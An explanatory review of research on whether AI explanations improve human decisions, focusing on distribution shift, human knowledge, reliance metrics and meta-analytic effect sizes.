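# Distribution shift and human knowledge as conditions for AI explanations to help

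## What does it mean for an explanation to help?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine-learning model proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan alongside a model's diagnosis, or a shopper sees a model's prediction of whether a used car is overpriced. Many such systems also display an explanation of why the model gave its answer. Researchers in explainable AI develop these explanations largely in the hope that seeing a model's reasons will help people tell its good advice from its bad advice.

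Experiments have mostly found that people who already see the model's answer gain very little accuracy, on average, from also seeing an explanation. But the benefit may vary, and researchers have proposed two conditions under which explanations should help more: the case differs from the data the model learned from, and the person knows something relevant that the model lacks. Under one theory, neither condition matters unless the person can check the model's answer.

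### Explanations and reliance

A feature-based explanation shows how much each part of the input (a word, an attribute, an image region) contributed to the model's answer. For a used car, it might show that high mileage pushed the model towards "overpriced" and recent registration pushed it the other way. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases, such as a few comparable cars, often with the model's answers and the true answers. Some systems offer a counterfactual explanation, which gives a small change to the input that would have flipped the answer, such as a price 800 euros lower. Language models have made a looser kind of explanation common, in which a few sentences of prose argue for the answer.

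Reliance refers to whether people follow the model's advice or override it. Overreliance means accepting the model's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, points out that someone who accepts everything an accurate system proposes will score well even though they are only complying.

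The goal is appropriate reliance, which can be defined in two ways. The strict definition is that people follow the model when it is right and not otherwise. The looser one is that they follow it when it is likely to be right, given what they could know at the time. If a shopper trusts a model with an excellent record on exactly this sort of car and the model turns out to be wrong, the shopper's reliance was appropriate only under the looser definition. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses expected outcomes. Its benchmark decision-maker chooses whichever answer, the human's or the AI's, has the higher expected score given the visible signals.

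### Three baselines

Experimenters can compare people who see a prediction and its explanation against people working alone, the model alone, or people who see the same prediction without the explanation. These comparisons answer different questions, and much confusion in this literature comes from mistaking one for another.

A person working without the AI is an easy baseline to beat. If the model is reasonably accurate, people who see its answers will usually do better than people who don't, even if the explanation is meaningless. This comparison therefore can't show whether the explanation helped, but it is still useful to a hospital that cannot legally automate a diagnosis and wants to know whether the whole system improves on its unaided doctors.

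The model alone is the baseline for deciding whether to keep a person involved at all. When the person and the model together are more accurate than either alone, they achieve complementary performance, which Bansal and colleagues used as the standard in a 2021 experiment and other researchers call synergy. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation either, because the person's skill and habits of trust affect the joint accuracy with or without an explanation.

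To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment needs a prediction-only group, which sees the model's answer without an explanation. If participants are assigned at random, any systematic difference in accuracy between this group and one that also sees explanations comes from the explanations. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared three groups on two-choice tasks, one of which was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. One group worked without AI, another saw predictions, and the third saw predictions with explanations. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations added no specific benefit. Without the prediction-only group, readers could have credited the explanations with the improvement.

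*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effects of the AI's prediction and its explanation within a single decision by revealing the prediction first and the explanation afterwards. This shows whether the explanation improves the decision or mainly changes people's confidence in it.

### The average result

Meta-analyses pool such experiments by putting every result on a common scale, usually Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. In one used-car experiment, for example, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, so a g of 0.1 would be a difference of a little over one percentage point.

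*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known synthesis. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which had to report results for the person alone, the model alone and the combination. On the outcomes measured, the combinations performed better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the model was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

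That average combines opposite results. In experiments where people outperformed the model, people and the model together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Where the model outperformed people, the two together did well below the model alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between AI systems that offered explanations and those that did not, and suggested that researchers might de-emphasise the topic. Their finding does not fully support that suggestion. The test compared different experiments, with different tasks, models and participants, and it measured each human-AI combination against the better of the person or the model alone. It did not directly compare people given explanations with people given only predictions.

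Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, analyzed 33 studies from 27 articles, all on classification tasks. In the comparison between explained and unexplained advice, which included 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by g = 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. Explained advice improved performance by 0.52 compared with no advice, so most of the benefit came from the prediction. The 0.09 may be an overestimate, because studies with a low risk of bias averaged 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while those with a high risk averaged 0.28. The kind of explanation made no detectable difference.

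In an earlier analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had only nine articles and estimated an effect of 0.07, which was not significant. The later analysis used three times as many articles and produced a more precise estimate that was almost the same.

In Haag's analysis, the results varied more than chance would produce, but most of the excess came from five comparisons. Without them, the share of variation not explained by sampling error fell from 50% to 15%. So there may be less variation for any condition to explain than the mixed reputation of this literature suggests. Perhaps experimenters have rarely created the circumstances in which explanations help, or perhaps those circumstances don't matter much.

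In a more recent analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read the experiments on generative AI. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 effect sizes that allow the comparison). This time, gains over people alone were larger for systems that explained themselves (p = 0.002). Because those gains are not measured against people who saw only the AI's predictions, the result is compatible with explanations adding almost nothing to predictions. The test was also exploratory, without a correction for the number of factors tested, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in their models and tasks.

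Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 2024 dataset because they suspected a different problem, that participants seldom got a chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, where people find out the correct answer after each case. When participants had both explanations and feedback, the human–AI combination tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, it clearly did worse (g = −0.31). None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so this is a correlation, and the favourable result is based on 24 effect sizes. It does suggest an alternative to the two proposed conditions, or perhaps something related to the theory about checking, since feedback is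 one way for people to learn when to trust a model.

### Why the same behaviour can win or lose

Part of the split between strong and weak models needs no psychology at all. Let a be the model's accuracy. Let q1 be the person's final accuracy on the cases where the model is right, and q0 the person's final accuracy on the cases where it is wrong. The model is right in a share a of cases and wrong in the remaining 1 − a, so

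joint accuracy = a·q1 + (1 − a)·q0.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, published an equivalent accounting for two-option decisions, in which final accuracy is the share of cases where the person follows correct advice plus the share where the person overrides wrong advice. (With more than two options, overriding a wrong answer isn't enough. The person also has to land on the right one, and q0 counts only those cases.)

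Subtracting the model's own accuracy a gives

gain over the model alone = (1 − a)·q0 − a·(1 − q1).

The term (1 − a)·q0 is the share of cases in which the person fixes a model error, and a·(1 − q1) is the share in which the person changes a correct model answer to a wrong one. As a rises, the person has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to get wrong.

A person with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.4 ends up right on 90% of the cases the model gets right and 40% of the cases it gets wrong. If the model is 85% accurate, the person gains 6 percentage points by correcting its errors and loses 8.5 by spoiling its correct answers, ending up 2.5 points less accurate than the model alone. If the model is 65% accurate, the same behavior gains 14 points and loses 6.5, for a net gain of 7.5. The person matches the model's accuracy when a = q0/(q0 + 1 − q1), which is 80% here.

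Complementary performance requires the pair to outperform the person alone as well as the model alone. At a = 0.65 the pair reaches 72.5%, which is complementary only if the person alone would have scored lower.

How often someone follows a model's advice is, by itself, a poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a model gets 7 of 10 decisions right and a person follows it on 7 of the 10. The person's final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which 7. But someone who follows a model too rarely can't be more accurate than it is. For a 90% accurate model, this happens when they follow it less than 80% of the time.

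Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust a model. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the model's accuracy was 73% on two different tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, which was still below the model's own accuracy. On classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the model. Since a is the same in both tasks, the difference must come from q1 and q0. Even if participants in the bird task never rejected a correct answer from the model, they must have answered correctly in at least about 63% of the cases it got wrong to reach 90%.

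A person's q1 and q0 can also vary with the model and the cases. People may grow warier of a model that fails often, and they may also struggle with the cases the model gets wrong. Holding q1 and q0 constant while a changes shows what accuracy alone would do, but real experiments will depart from this assumption.

### What the explanation itself adds

The model's accuracy is the same in the explanation group and in the prediction-only group. If Δq1 and Δq0 are the changes that the explanation makes to q1 and q0, then

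effect of the explanation = a·Δq1 + (1 − a)·Δq0.

Suppose an explanation only makes people agree with the advice more often, whether or not the advice is right, so that q1 rises by 5 points and q0 falls by 5. This adds 3.5 points of accuracy at a = 0.85 and 1.5 points at a = 0.65, but it lowers accuracy when a is below 0.5. People are no better at spotting errors in any of these cases. In a two-option task, people follow correct advice at the rate q1 and wrong advice at the rate 1 − q0, so one can check this by confirming that the gap between those rates has not changed.

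Now suppose instead that an explanation exposes errors, raising q0 by 10 points and leaving q1 unchanged. Its value follows the opposite pattern, as the following table shows. Effects are in percentage points, and the starting point is the person from the earlier example.

| Model accuracy a | Gain over the model, without explanation | Effect of an explanation that only increases agreement | Effect of an explanation that exposes errors |
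|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | −2.5 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| 0.65 | +7.5 | +1.5 | +3.5 |
| 0.50 | +15.0 | 0 | +5.0 |

When the model is 85% accurate, the explanation that merely increases agreement with it looks like the better one. It raises the accuracy of the human-model pair from 82.5% to 86%, above that of the model alone. An experimenter who recorded only final accuracy could truthfully report that explanations had made the pair outperform the model, but this would badly mislead anyone who planned to use the system where the model is less accurate.

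Something close to this happened in the used-car experiment. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices in 16 listings each were reasonable or overpriced, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. They selected listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Half of the participants also read the model's written reasons. The reasons raised the rate of following correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate of overriding wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy therefore rose by 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 3 points, and the improvement passed the experiment's preregistered test.

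Participants' accuracy rose from roughly 62% to 65%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all of the AI's advice. The explanations did not detectably help them tell correct advice from wrong advice.

Mishra and colleagues also tested a second display, which showed what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical data alone. With this display, people followed correct advice 4.9 percentage points more often and overrode wrong advice 6.1 points less often, almost exactly the pure-agreement pattern. With the model at 75% accuracy, the estimated net effect was still positive, at about 2 points, but not statistically significant. If those two changes stayed the same, the display would do net harm if the model's accuracy fell below about 55%.

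### The two conditions and the theory about checking

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution, and inputs that differ from it systematically are out-of-distribution. For example, a price model trained on German listings would face a shift if a Norwegian website adopted it. Liu, Lai and Tan tested experimentally whether explanations help more under distribution shift. A shift usually lowers the model's accuracy, a. That alone can make people assisted by the model more accurate than the model alone when they were previously less accurate, even if explanations don't help them. A lower a also makes explanations that expose errors more valuable and those that merely persuade less valuable. The condition therefore depends on a further claim, that explanations on unfamiliar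 inputs expose errors and so raise q0, and a drop in the model's accuracy is no evidence for that claim.

The knowledge condition covers task-specific intuition and private information. Task-specific intuition is what a person already believes about how inputs relate to true answers, whether correct or not, such as that fake hotel reviews are overly enthusiastic or that a taxi's mileage is worse than a commuter's. Private information consists of facts about the case available to the person but not the model, such as the noise the gearbox made on the test drive. A shopper with either one might notice from an explanation what the model got wrong or left out. But when intuition is mistaken, an explanation that conflicts with it will lead the person to reject good advice, which lowers q1.

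How much people should trust their intuition depends on where the true answers come from. In an emulation task, human judgement defines the true answer. The used-car study used this kind of task, since three automotive experts decided which prices were reasonable. In a discovery task, the true answer is a fact about the world, and people often get it wrong, as they do when predicting who will reoffend.

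The theory about checking is based on verifiability, which is how easily and reliably a person can use the explanation to establish whether the model's answer is correct. Suppose a model classifies a car as overpriced, and the explanation is that the door has rust on it. The shopper can check the photograph for rust, but the photograph doesn't establish whether the rust justifies a lower price. If the explanation is that similar cars sell for less, the shopper would have to find those cars, so the explanation saves very little work.

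## Do explanations help more on inputs unlike the training data?

In most experiments on AI advice, researchers split one dataset at random, train the model on one part and show people cases from the other, so people see cases much like those in the training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argued that this design tests the model under its most favorable conditions and leaves people little to contribute. Models in use receive cases that differ from their training data, and Liu and colleagues expected people to perform better relative to the model on those cases.

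The argument that explanations help more on out-of-distribution inputs combines three claims. Models make more mistakes on these inputs, so a person has more to correct. People lose less accuracy than the model does, because they don't depend on the patterns in one dataset. And an explanation shows which patterns the model is applying, so a person can notice when one of them no longer holds. Suppose a model learned from defendants over 25 that a clean record predicts good behaviour on bail. A clean record is much weaker evidence for an 18-year-old, who has had little time to acquire a criminal record. A person who sees only the model's answer may accept it, but could object if an explanation showed that the answer depends on the clean record.

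Only the claim about noticing failed patterns concerns explanations. To test it, a study must measure people's accuracy with and without the explanation, on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, and show everyone the model's prediction. The claim requires the explanation to improve accuracy more out of distribution. A fall in the model's accuracy adds little to this improvement by itself. If an explanation raised the share of model errors that people correct by 10 percentage points on all inputs, a 13-point fall in the model's accuracy would add 1.3 points to its benefit. The extra benefit can be large only if the explanation raises that share by more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

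### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

Liu and colleagues used three tasks, two of them about defendants in the United States. With the ICPSR dataset, participants predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release by missing a court date or getting arrested again. With the COMPAS dataset, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third task, BIOS, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

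The researchers created a distribution shift by withholding part of each dataset from training. The ICPSR model was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over, and the COMPAS model only on those aged 26 or over, so younger defendants were out-of-distribution. The BIOS model was trained only on biographies of at least 281 characters. All three were linear models, which add up a fixed weight for each word or attribute value.

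For each task, 1,296 crowdworkers took part, 216 in each of six groups. After a short training phase, each person judged 10 in-distribution and 10 out-of-distribution cases, drawn at random from a pool of 180 of each. One group never had assistance. Two groups saw the model's predictions and explanations only during training, one with static explanations and the other with interactive ones. The remaining three groups also saw a prediction and an explanation for every case they judged. One of these had static explanations throughout, one had interactive explanations throughout, and one trained with interactive explanations and then switched to static ones.

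The static explanation coloured the attributes or words that pushed the model towards or away from its answer. The interactive version also let participants change a defendant's attributes or delete words from a biography and see whether the prediction changed.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, no group saw predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't isolate what the explanations added. The researchers referred readers to earlier work on that question.

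### Why the gap to the model narrowed

The following table compares the unassisted group with the model on the same cases. Accuracies are percentages.

| Task | Inputs | Unassisted people | Model | People minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | In-distribution | 60.9 | 68.4 | −7.5 |
| ICPSR | Out-of-distribution | 55.9 | 55.0 | +0.9 |
| COMPAS | In-distribution | 60.0 | 65.5 | −5.5 |
| COMPAS | Out-of-distribution | 54.5 | 56.1 | −1.6 |
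| BIOS | In-distribution | 63.5 | 84.1 | −20.6 |
| BIOS | Out-of-distribution | 68.4 | 76.6 | −8.2 |

In ICPSR, people were 7.5 points less accurate than the model in distribution and 0.9 points more accurate out of distribution. They moved ahead because the model's accuracy fell by 13.4 points, while theirs fell by 5.0. In COMPAS, people lost 5.5 points and the model lost 9.4. People did better out of distribution only in BIOS, where they gained 4.9 points and the model lost 7.5.

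These participants never saw a prediction or an explanation, so when the gap also narrows in a group that did see them, the explanation may not have contributed.

The way Liu and colleagues chose their cases probably exaggerated the narrowing. They compared several ways of splitting each dataset and kept the one with the largest drop in the model's accuracy. Then they drew test cases using five random seeds and kept the draw with the largest drop. A drop chosen this way is partly luck. They note that the in-distribution ICPSR cases they drew were easier for the model than those in the full test set. There is no reason to expect this luck to affect people equally, so the selection tends to widen the model's lead in distribution and shrink it out of distribution. This was a reasonable way to get a visible shift to study, but the size of the narrowing is a poor guide to the effect of a typical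 shift.

Assisted groups did not do much better. In distribution, all six groups were significantly less accurate than the model in every task. Out of distribution, this was still true in BIOS, but in the two recidivism tasks a few groups were slightly, though not significantly, more accurate than the model. The largest gain over the model in ICPSR was among people who trained with interactive explanations and then judged the cases without help. People who had interactive explanations throughout were slightly less accurate than the model.

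The performance gap between participants and the model was smaller out of distribution in almost every group. The exception in ICPSR was the group that trained with static explanations and then worked without help. For the unassisted COMPAS group, the paper's main text lists the narrowing as significant, but a figure caption does not.

Bansal and colleagues proposed that complementary performance is most likely when people and the model are about equally accurate. On younger defendants in ICPSR, people and the model were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy, but no group significantly outperformed the model. Liu and colleagues concluded that similar accuracy isn't enough for complementary performance.

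In the recidivism tasks, people given AI predictions and explanations were also not detectably more accurate than people working alone. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the six groups, either in or out of distribution, so there is little sign that explanations help more under distribution shift.

On BIOS, by contrast, the three groups that saw predictions and explanations while judging were more accurate in distribution than the three that didn't. Most of these differences remained out of distribution. But only the unassisted group did significantly better on short biographies than on long ones, so the advantage of assistance seems to have shrunk. Worse predictions from the model could easily have caused this. The explanations themselves might still have helped more out of distribution, but detecting that would have required a group that saw only predictions.

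Even a prediction-only group might not have been enough to detect an extra benefit of explanations out of distribution. With 216 people judging 10 cases of each kind, each group's accuracy on each kind has a standard error of about one percentage point, if one treats the judgements as independent. Estimating the extra benefit involves four such accuracies, so its standard error would be about two points, and the benefit would have had to be around four points to reach significance. In Haag's meta-analysis, the average effect of adding an explanation at all was only about a point on a typical accuracy scale.

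### Did people catch more of the model's errors?

Liu and colleagues also measured how often participants agreed with the model when it was right and when it was wrong. In ICPSR, all six groups agreed with the model's wrong answers significantly less often out of distribution than in distribution. The researchers took this as a sign that people can detect the model's mistakes more accurately under distribution shift.

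But three of those six groups saw no predictions while judging. Their "agreement" means only that they independently reached the same answer as the model, so they could not have been detecting its mistakes. Since the pattern appears in these groups too, a simpler reading is that people's own opinions about younger defendants less often matched the predictions of a model trained on older ones.

On in-distribution cases, people and the model made many of the same mistakes. In both recidivism tasks, people agreed with the model's wrong answers about as often as with its right ones, or slightly more often. The unassisted ICPSR group was 60.9% accurate on cases where the model was 68.4% accurate. If they agreed with right and wrong answers equally often, both rates must have been about 80%, because 0.684 × 0.80 + 0.316 × 0.20 is about 0.61. They would then have been right in only about a fifth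 of the cases that the model got wrong. People and the model were probably relying on the same obvious signs. When asked what had influenced them most, ICPSR participants largely named the attributes that best predict the outcome, such as an earlier failure to appear in court.

Every ICPSR group except the unassisted one also agreed less with the model's correct answers on out-of-distribution inputs. People agreed less with the model in general, though the drop was larger where it was wrong. In COMPAS, agreement with the model's wrong answers fell significantly in three groups, only one of which could see the predictions.

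BIOS showed almost the reverse. Agreement with wrong answers hardly changed, except in the unassisted group, while agreement with correct answers rose in five of the six groups. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer biographies make people more confident, so they overrule the model more often when it is right. This may explain some of the behaviour of people who saw predictions, but it can't explain the same rise in the unassisted group, which had no predictions to overrule. Perhaps the short biographies were easier to classify, since the unassisted group was more accurate on them.

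A more informative comparison is between people who saw the model's answers and explanations and people who saw neither, on the same inputs. On out-of-distribution ICPSR cases, all three assisted groups agreed with the model's wrong answers significantly more often than unassisted people did. The same was true in BIOS. Assistance therefore led people to accept more of the model's errors on the inputs where explanations were supposed to help them resist. Showing the predictions alone would probably have this effect, and the explanations may have reduced or increased it.

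These explanations may not have been able to reveal the shift, because a linear model gives each attribute value a fixed weight. The display therefore shows a given number of prior arrests in the same colour for a 20-year-old as for a 50-year-old, and it doesn't mark the 20-year-old as unlike the training data. To notice the shift, a participant would already need to know that an arrest record means something different at that age, and apply this knowledge to the right attribute.

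In interviews with 15 people before the main experiment, participants objected to some of the model's patterns. One thought drug offences were too minor to count towards a violation. Another asked why a violent charge counted towards compliance rather than violation. Liu and colleagues think this pattern may be real, because defendants facing serious consequences have more reason to behave. If so, the explanation had drawn attention to a valid pattern that looked wrong. Under distribution shift, people have the harder task of spotting patterns that no longer hold but still seem plausible.

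### Letting people experiment with the model

Interactive explanations seem better suited to inputs unlike the training data. A participant who is unsure how the model treats young defendants can move the age slider and see how the prediction changes. Liu and colleagues expected this to help people criticise wrong predictions.

Interactive explanations did not improve accuracy over static ones in any task, in or out of distribution, and they did not reduce agreement with wrong answers. In ICPSR, people who had interactive explanations throughout agreed with the model's wrong answers more often than any other group. They still tended to find the assistance more useful in both recidivism tasks, so asking users whether an explanation helped would have been misleading.

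Interactive explanations may also have changed what people paid attention to. In ICPSR, participants who used them were more likely to say that age and offence type had influenced their decisions, and less likely to mention prior convictions. In COMPAS, they mentioned race and sex more often and the degree of the charge less often. Liu and colleagues worry that the tool reinforced existing biases. The evidence is preliminary because it relies on what people reported afterwards, and race is among the three attributes that best predict the outcome in the COMPAS data. Still, the shift towards age in ICPSR is striking because the model was not trained on defendants under 25. Trying different ages shows how the model's prediction changes with age, and a participant could easily mistake this for evidence about how behaviour changes with age.

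In the interviews, participants tended either to ignore the interactive controls or to play with them at length. One said they understood how the controls worked but not what to do with them. The researchers added an instructional video and a reminder before the main experiment, so its null result isn't only due to people not knowing the controls were there. People might still do better if software suggested which changes to try, as Liu and colleagues propose.

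### Are people more robust to shift?

The recidivism results give limited support to the idea that people lose less accuracy than models on inputs unlike the training data. Both unassisted people and the model were less accurate on younger defendants. In ICPSR, people lost 46% of their advantage over guessing, which would be right half the time, and the model lost 73%. In COMPAS, the losses were similar, at 55% for people and 61% for the model.

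The participants were crowdworkers with no special experience of defendants, and judges might do better. The general argument for human robustness is that people can draw on a lifetime of varied experience when one pattern fails. This argument is more plausible for recognising a dog in a blurry photograph than for predicting who will miss a court date.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared people and models on photographs. They point out that "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning for people, who have no finite training set to deviate from. Instead, they ranked distortions by how much trouble people had with them. Their data came from an existing collection in which people and models sorted objects into 16 categories after experimenters had blurred the images, reduced the contrast, added noise or distorted them in other ways. For each type and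 strength of distortion, they calculated

score = (mean human accuracy on distorted images − mean human accuracy on clean images) / standard deviation on clean images,

with each accuracy first converted to log-odds. The more negative the score, the harder people found the distortion.

People's accuracy under these distortions differed significantly from their accuracy on clean images in 58 of 65 conditions, and they were only guessing under the most extreme distortions. But their accuracy varied less across types of distortion than the models' accuracy did. Models typically did better than people on clean or nearly clean images, while people often did better under heavy blur. The ranking of people and models was much the same under heavy loss of contrast as under milder loss. Only four people judged each condition, so the individual comparisons are less certain than the overall pattern.

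Whether people are more robust than a model therefore depends on what has changed, which makes the condition hard to use in practice. A hospital might know that its new scanner produces different images from the old one, but not whether its radiologists handle that kind of difference better than its model does.

Xu and colleagues also examined whether people and models failed on the same images, using a measure that discounts the overlap expected from their accuracies alone. For almost every model, two people's errors overlapped more with each other than a person's errors did with the model's. Convolutional networks, an older family of image models, had almost no such overlap with people under heavy blur or noise. Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, were the most consistently similar to people.

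Xu and colleagues treat human-like errors as an advantage because they make a model's failures easier to predict. In joint decisions, however, such errors are also a disadvantage, because a person can correct a model's mistake on an image only if the person recognises the object, and this is less likely when both tend to fail on the same images. If newer models fail more like people, users may find the failures easier to anticipate but still be unable to correct them. The experiment involved no joint decisions or explanations, so it shows only how much a person could help.

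### Shared errors and uncertainty about the model

Shared errors become a bigger problem when a person doesn't know how good the AI is, as is usual after a shift. Byun and Wilder (2026) analysed this mathematically in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. In their basic model, a person wants to estimate an unknown quantity θ, such as the effect of a drug. The person has their own estimate H, and an AI supplies a signal A, each of which reflects θ with some error. The person's final answer is H + b·A, where they choose b to reduce the expected squared error.

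A scientist can ask a language model to forecast a hundred experiments in an afternoon and easily compare its forecasts with their own, but finding out how the forecasts relate to the truth requires running the experiments. Byun and Wilder therefore assume that the person knows how all the quantities vary together except for the covariance between the AI's forecast, A, and the truth, θ.

If the person knew that covariance too, they could benefit from any AI signal that wasn't completely redundant. When they don't know it, they need a value of b that helps under every possibility they consider plausible. Expanding the squared error shows that a small positive b helps only if A is positively correlated with what the person's estimate misses, θ − H. Their covariance is

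Cov(A, θ − H) = s·Cov(A, θ) − Cov(errors),

where s is the share of the variance in the person's estimate that is error, and Cov(errors) is the covariance between the person's errors and the AI's. Let δ be the lowest plausible value of Cov(A, θ), and let γ be the highest plausible value of Cov(errors). Then some positive b is guaranteed to help if and only if

γ < s·δ.

Suppose s = 0.4 and γ = 0.1. A person who is confident that δ is at least 0.5 can safely use the AI, because 0.1 is less than 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the AI then faces a new kind of case, and the person will assume only that δ is at least 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.08, which is less than γ. The person can no longer be sure of gaining anything from the AI, even though it may be as good as before. If the AI's errors were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, any δ above zero would be enough.

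When more of a person's own estimate is noise, s is larger and the condition for benefiting from the AI is easier to meet. Byun and Wilder describe this as a movement towards automation: when errors are positively correlated, the person gains from the AI mainly because their own judgement is poor.

Byun and Wilder then compared predictions by people and language models on forecasting and social-science questions. Their errors were positively correlated, which is the difficult case. Telling the models to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not always eliminate it.

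This analysis doesn't include explanations, but it suggests what a useful one would have to do. It could give the person good reason to believe that the AI's answer tracks the truth on this new kind of case, which would raise δ. Or it could show that the AI relied on the same evidence as the person, so that the person stops treating its agreement as independent confirmation. An explanation that only made the AI seem more convincing would raise the person's assumed δ without justification, leading them to use the AI in cases where they shouldn't.

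### When unfamiliar cases also feel harder

People don't necessarily become more sceptical of a model on out-of-distribution inputs. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You’d Better Stop!*, studied reliance under covariate shift, a kind of distribution shift in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and true answers doesn't. According to the summary by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, people relied more on the model out of distribution because they thought they were doing worse on those cases themselves.

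This is understandable, since people can feel when a task is hard for them but often have no similar sign that the model is performing worse. It may even be sensible when a shift hurts the person's performance more than the model's. But it weakens the argument that people will contribute more under shift, because they may defer to the model just when it has become less reliable.

The finding seems to conflict with ICPSR, where people agreed with the model less often on out-of-distribution inputs, but agreement is different from reliance. If people's own opinions diverge from the model's on unfamiliar inputs, they can agree with it less often overall while giving its advice more weight in each decision.

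An experiment by Zhang and colleagues bears on what explanations do when cases are hard. It used the same five professions as the BIOS task and included a prediction-only group, which Liu and colleagues lacked. Of the 200 participants, 97 saw the model's predictions with word highlights and 103 saw the predictions alone. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the model had misclassified. Each participant judged five of these with the model's advice, mixed in with 14 biographies that it had classified correctly.

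The researchers measured how difficult each decision was by how much people without AI assistance disagreed about it:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) / 0.8.

The difficulty is 0 if everyone chooses the same profession and 1 if their answers are spread evenly over all five. The highlights reduced overreliance on easy decisions. This effect disappeared as difficulty rose, and the highlights may have increased overreliance on the hardest decisions.

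Zhang and colleagues did not vary whether the biographies were out-of-distribution, but their result suggests that the effect of a shift on explanations depends on whether it makes the decision hard for the person. Decisions about young defendants were hard for both people and the model, so highlighting words or attributes should do little good there. Short biographies were harder for the model but apparently easier for people, so highlights would have a better chance of helping. This was the most promising of the three shifts, but unfortunately the BIOS experiment had no prediction-only group.

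This inference is limited because Zhang and colleagues chose biographies on which most people in a preliminary study disagreed with the model. On the easy biographies, participants would usually have already had the right answer in mind, or at least one different from the model's, and the highlights helped them stick to it. The analysis also covered only the model's wrong answers. If the highlights also made people reject correct answers more often, they would improve accuracy less than the reduction in overreliance suggests.

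### Training people and warning them

If people can't tell from an explanation that an input is unlike the model's training data, perhaps they can learn to be more critical of its advice in general. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried to teach this with a debugging exercise. They reasoned that people need to judge each piece of advice for themselves, because a model's accuracy on a test set is an unreliable guide once the data change.

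Their 234 participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine. They first gave their own answer, then saw the model's answer with highlighted words, and could change their minds. Everyone judged two batches of 10 reviews, on which the model was 80% accurate. Between the batches, three of the four groups worked through eight reviews in which they corrected misleading highlights, said whether the model was right, and got feedback after each review. The model was right on half of these eight. The fourth group judged the same number of reviews without the exercise.

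After the exercise, participants' accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. They switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one less often (30% of the time, down from 38%), and they were no better at keeping a right answer when the model was wrong (61%, compared with 64% before). Of these changes, He and colleagues report only the drop in accuracy as clearly significant. Fatigue may explain part of that drop, since the sessions lasted 51 minutes on average and the study compared earlier and later judgements by the same people.

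This experiment did not test whether explanations help more under shift, because both batches came from the same dataset and every group saw highlights. But the exercise did, in effect, shift the model's accuracy, since participants practised on cases where it was right half the time and then returned to cases where it was right 80% of the time. The group that saw the model's mistakes and misleading highlights first showed the clearest drop in reliance. Across all the groups, participants guessed that the model had been right on about 5.8 of the 10 reviews in each batch, when the true number was 8. They were already too sceptical of the model, so teaching them about its weaknesses was the wrong remedy. The lesson might have done less harm with a worse model, but participants didn't get better at resisting wrong advice, so there is no sign that it would have made them more accurate.

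Software can also tell people when an input is unfamiliar. Park et al. (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, did this for medical predictions. They used detectors to estimate how far an input is from the training data and converted the result into a score from 0 to 100. They set the scale so that about 95% of in-distribution inputs would score at least 90. In their user study, the score helped participants trust only high-scoring results when making a medical decision.

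A low score is a sign that the input is unlike the model's training data, which the coloured attributes in the recidivism tasks could not show. The score gives no reasons for the model's answer, but a person could examine the explanation more carefully when the score is low. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that systems should show how closely a case resembles the training data.

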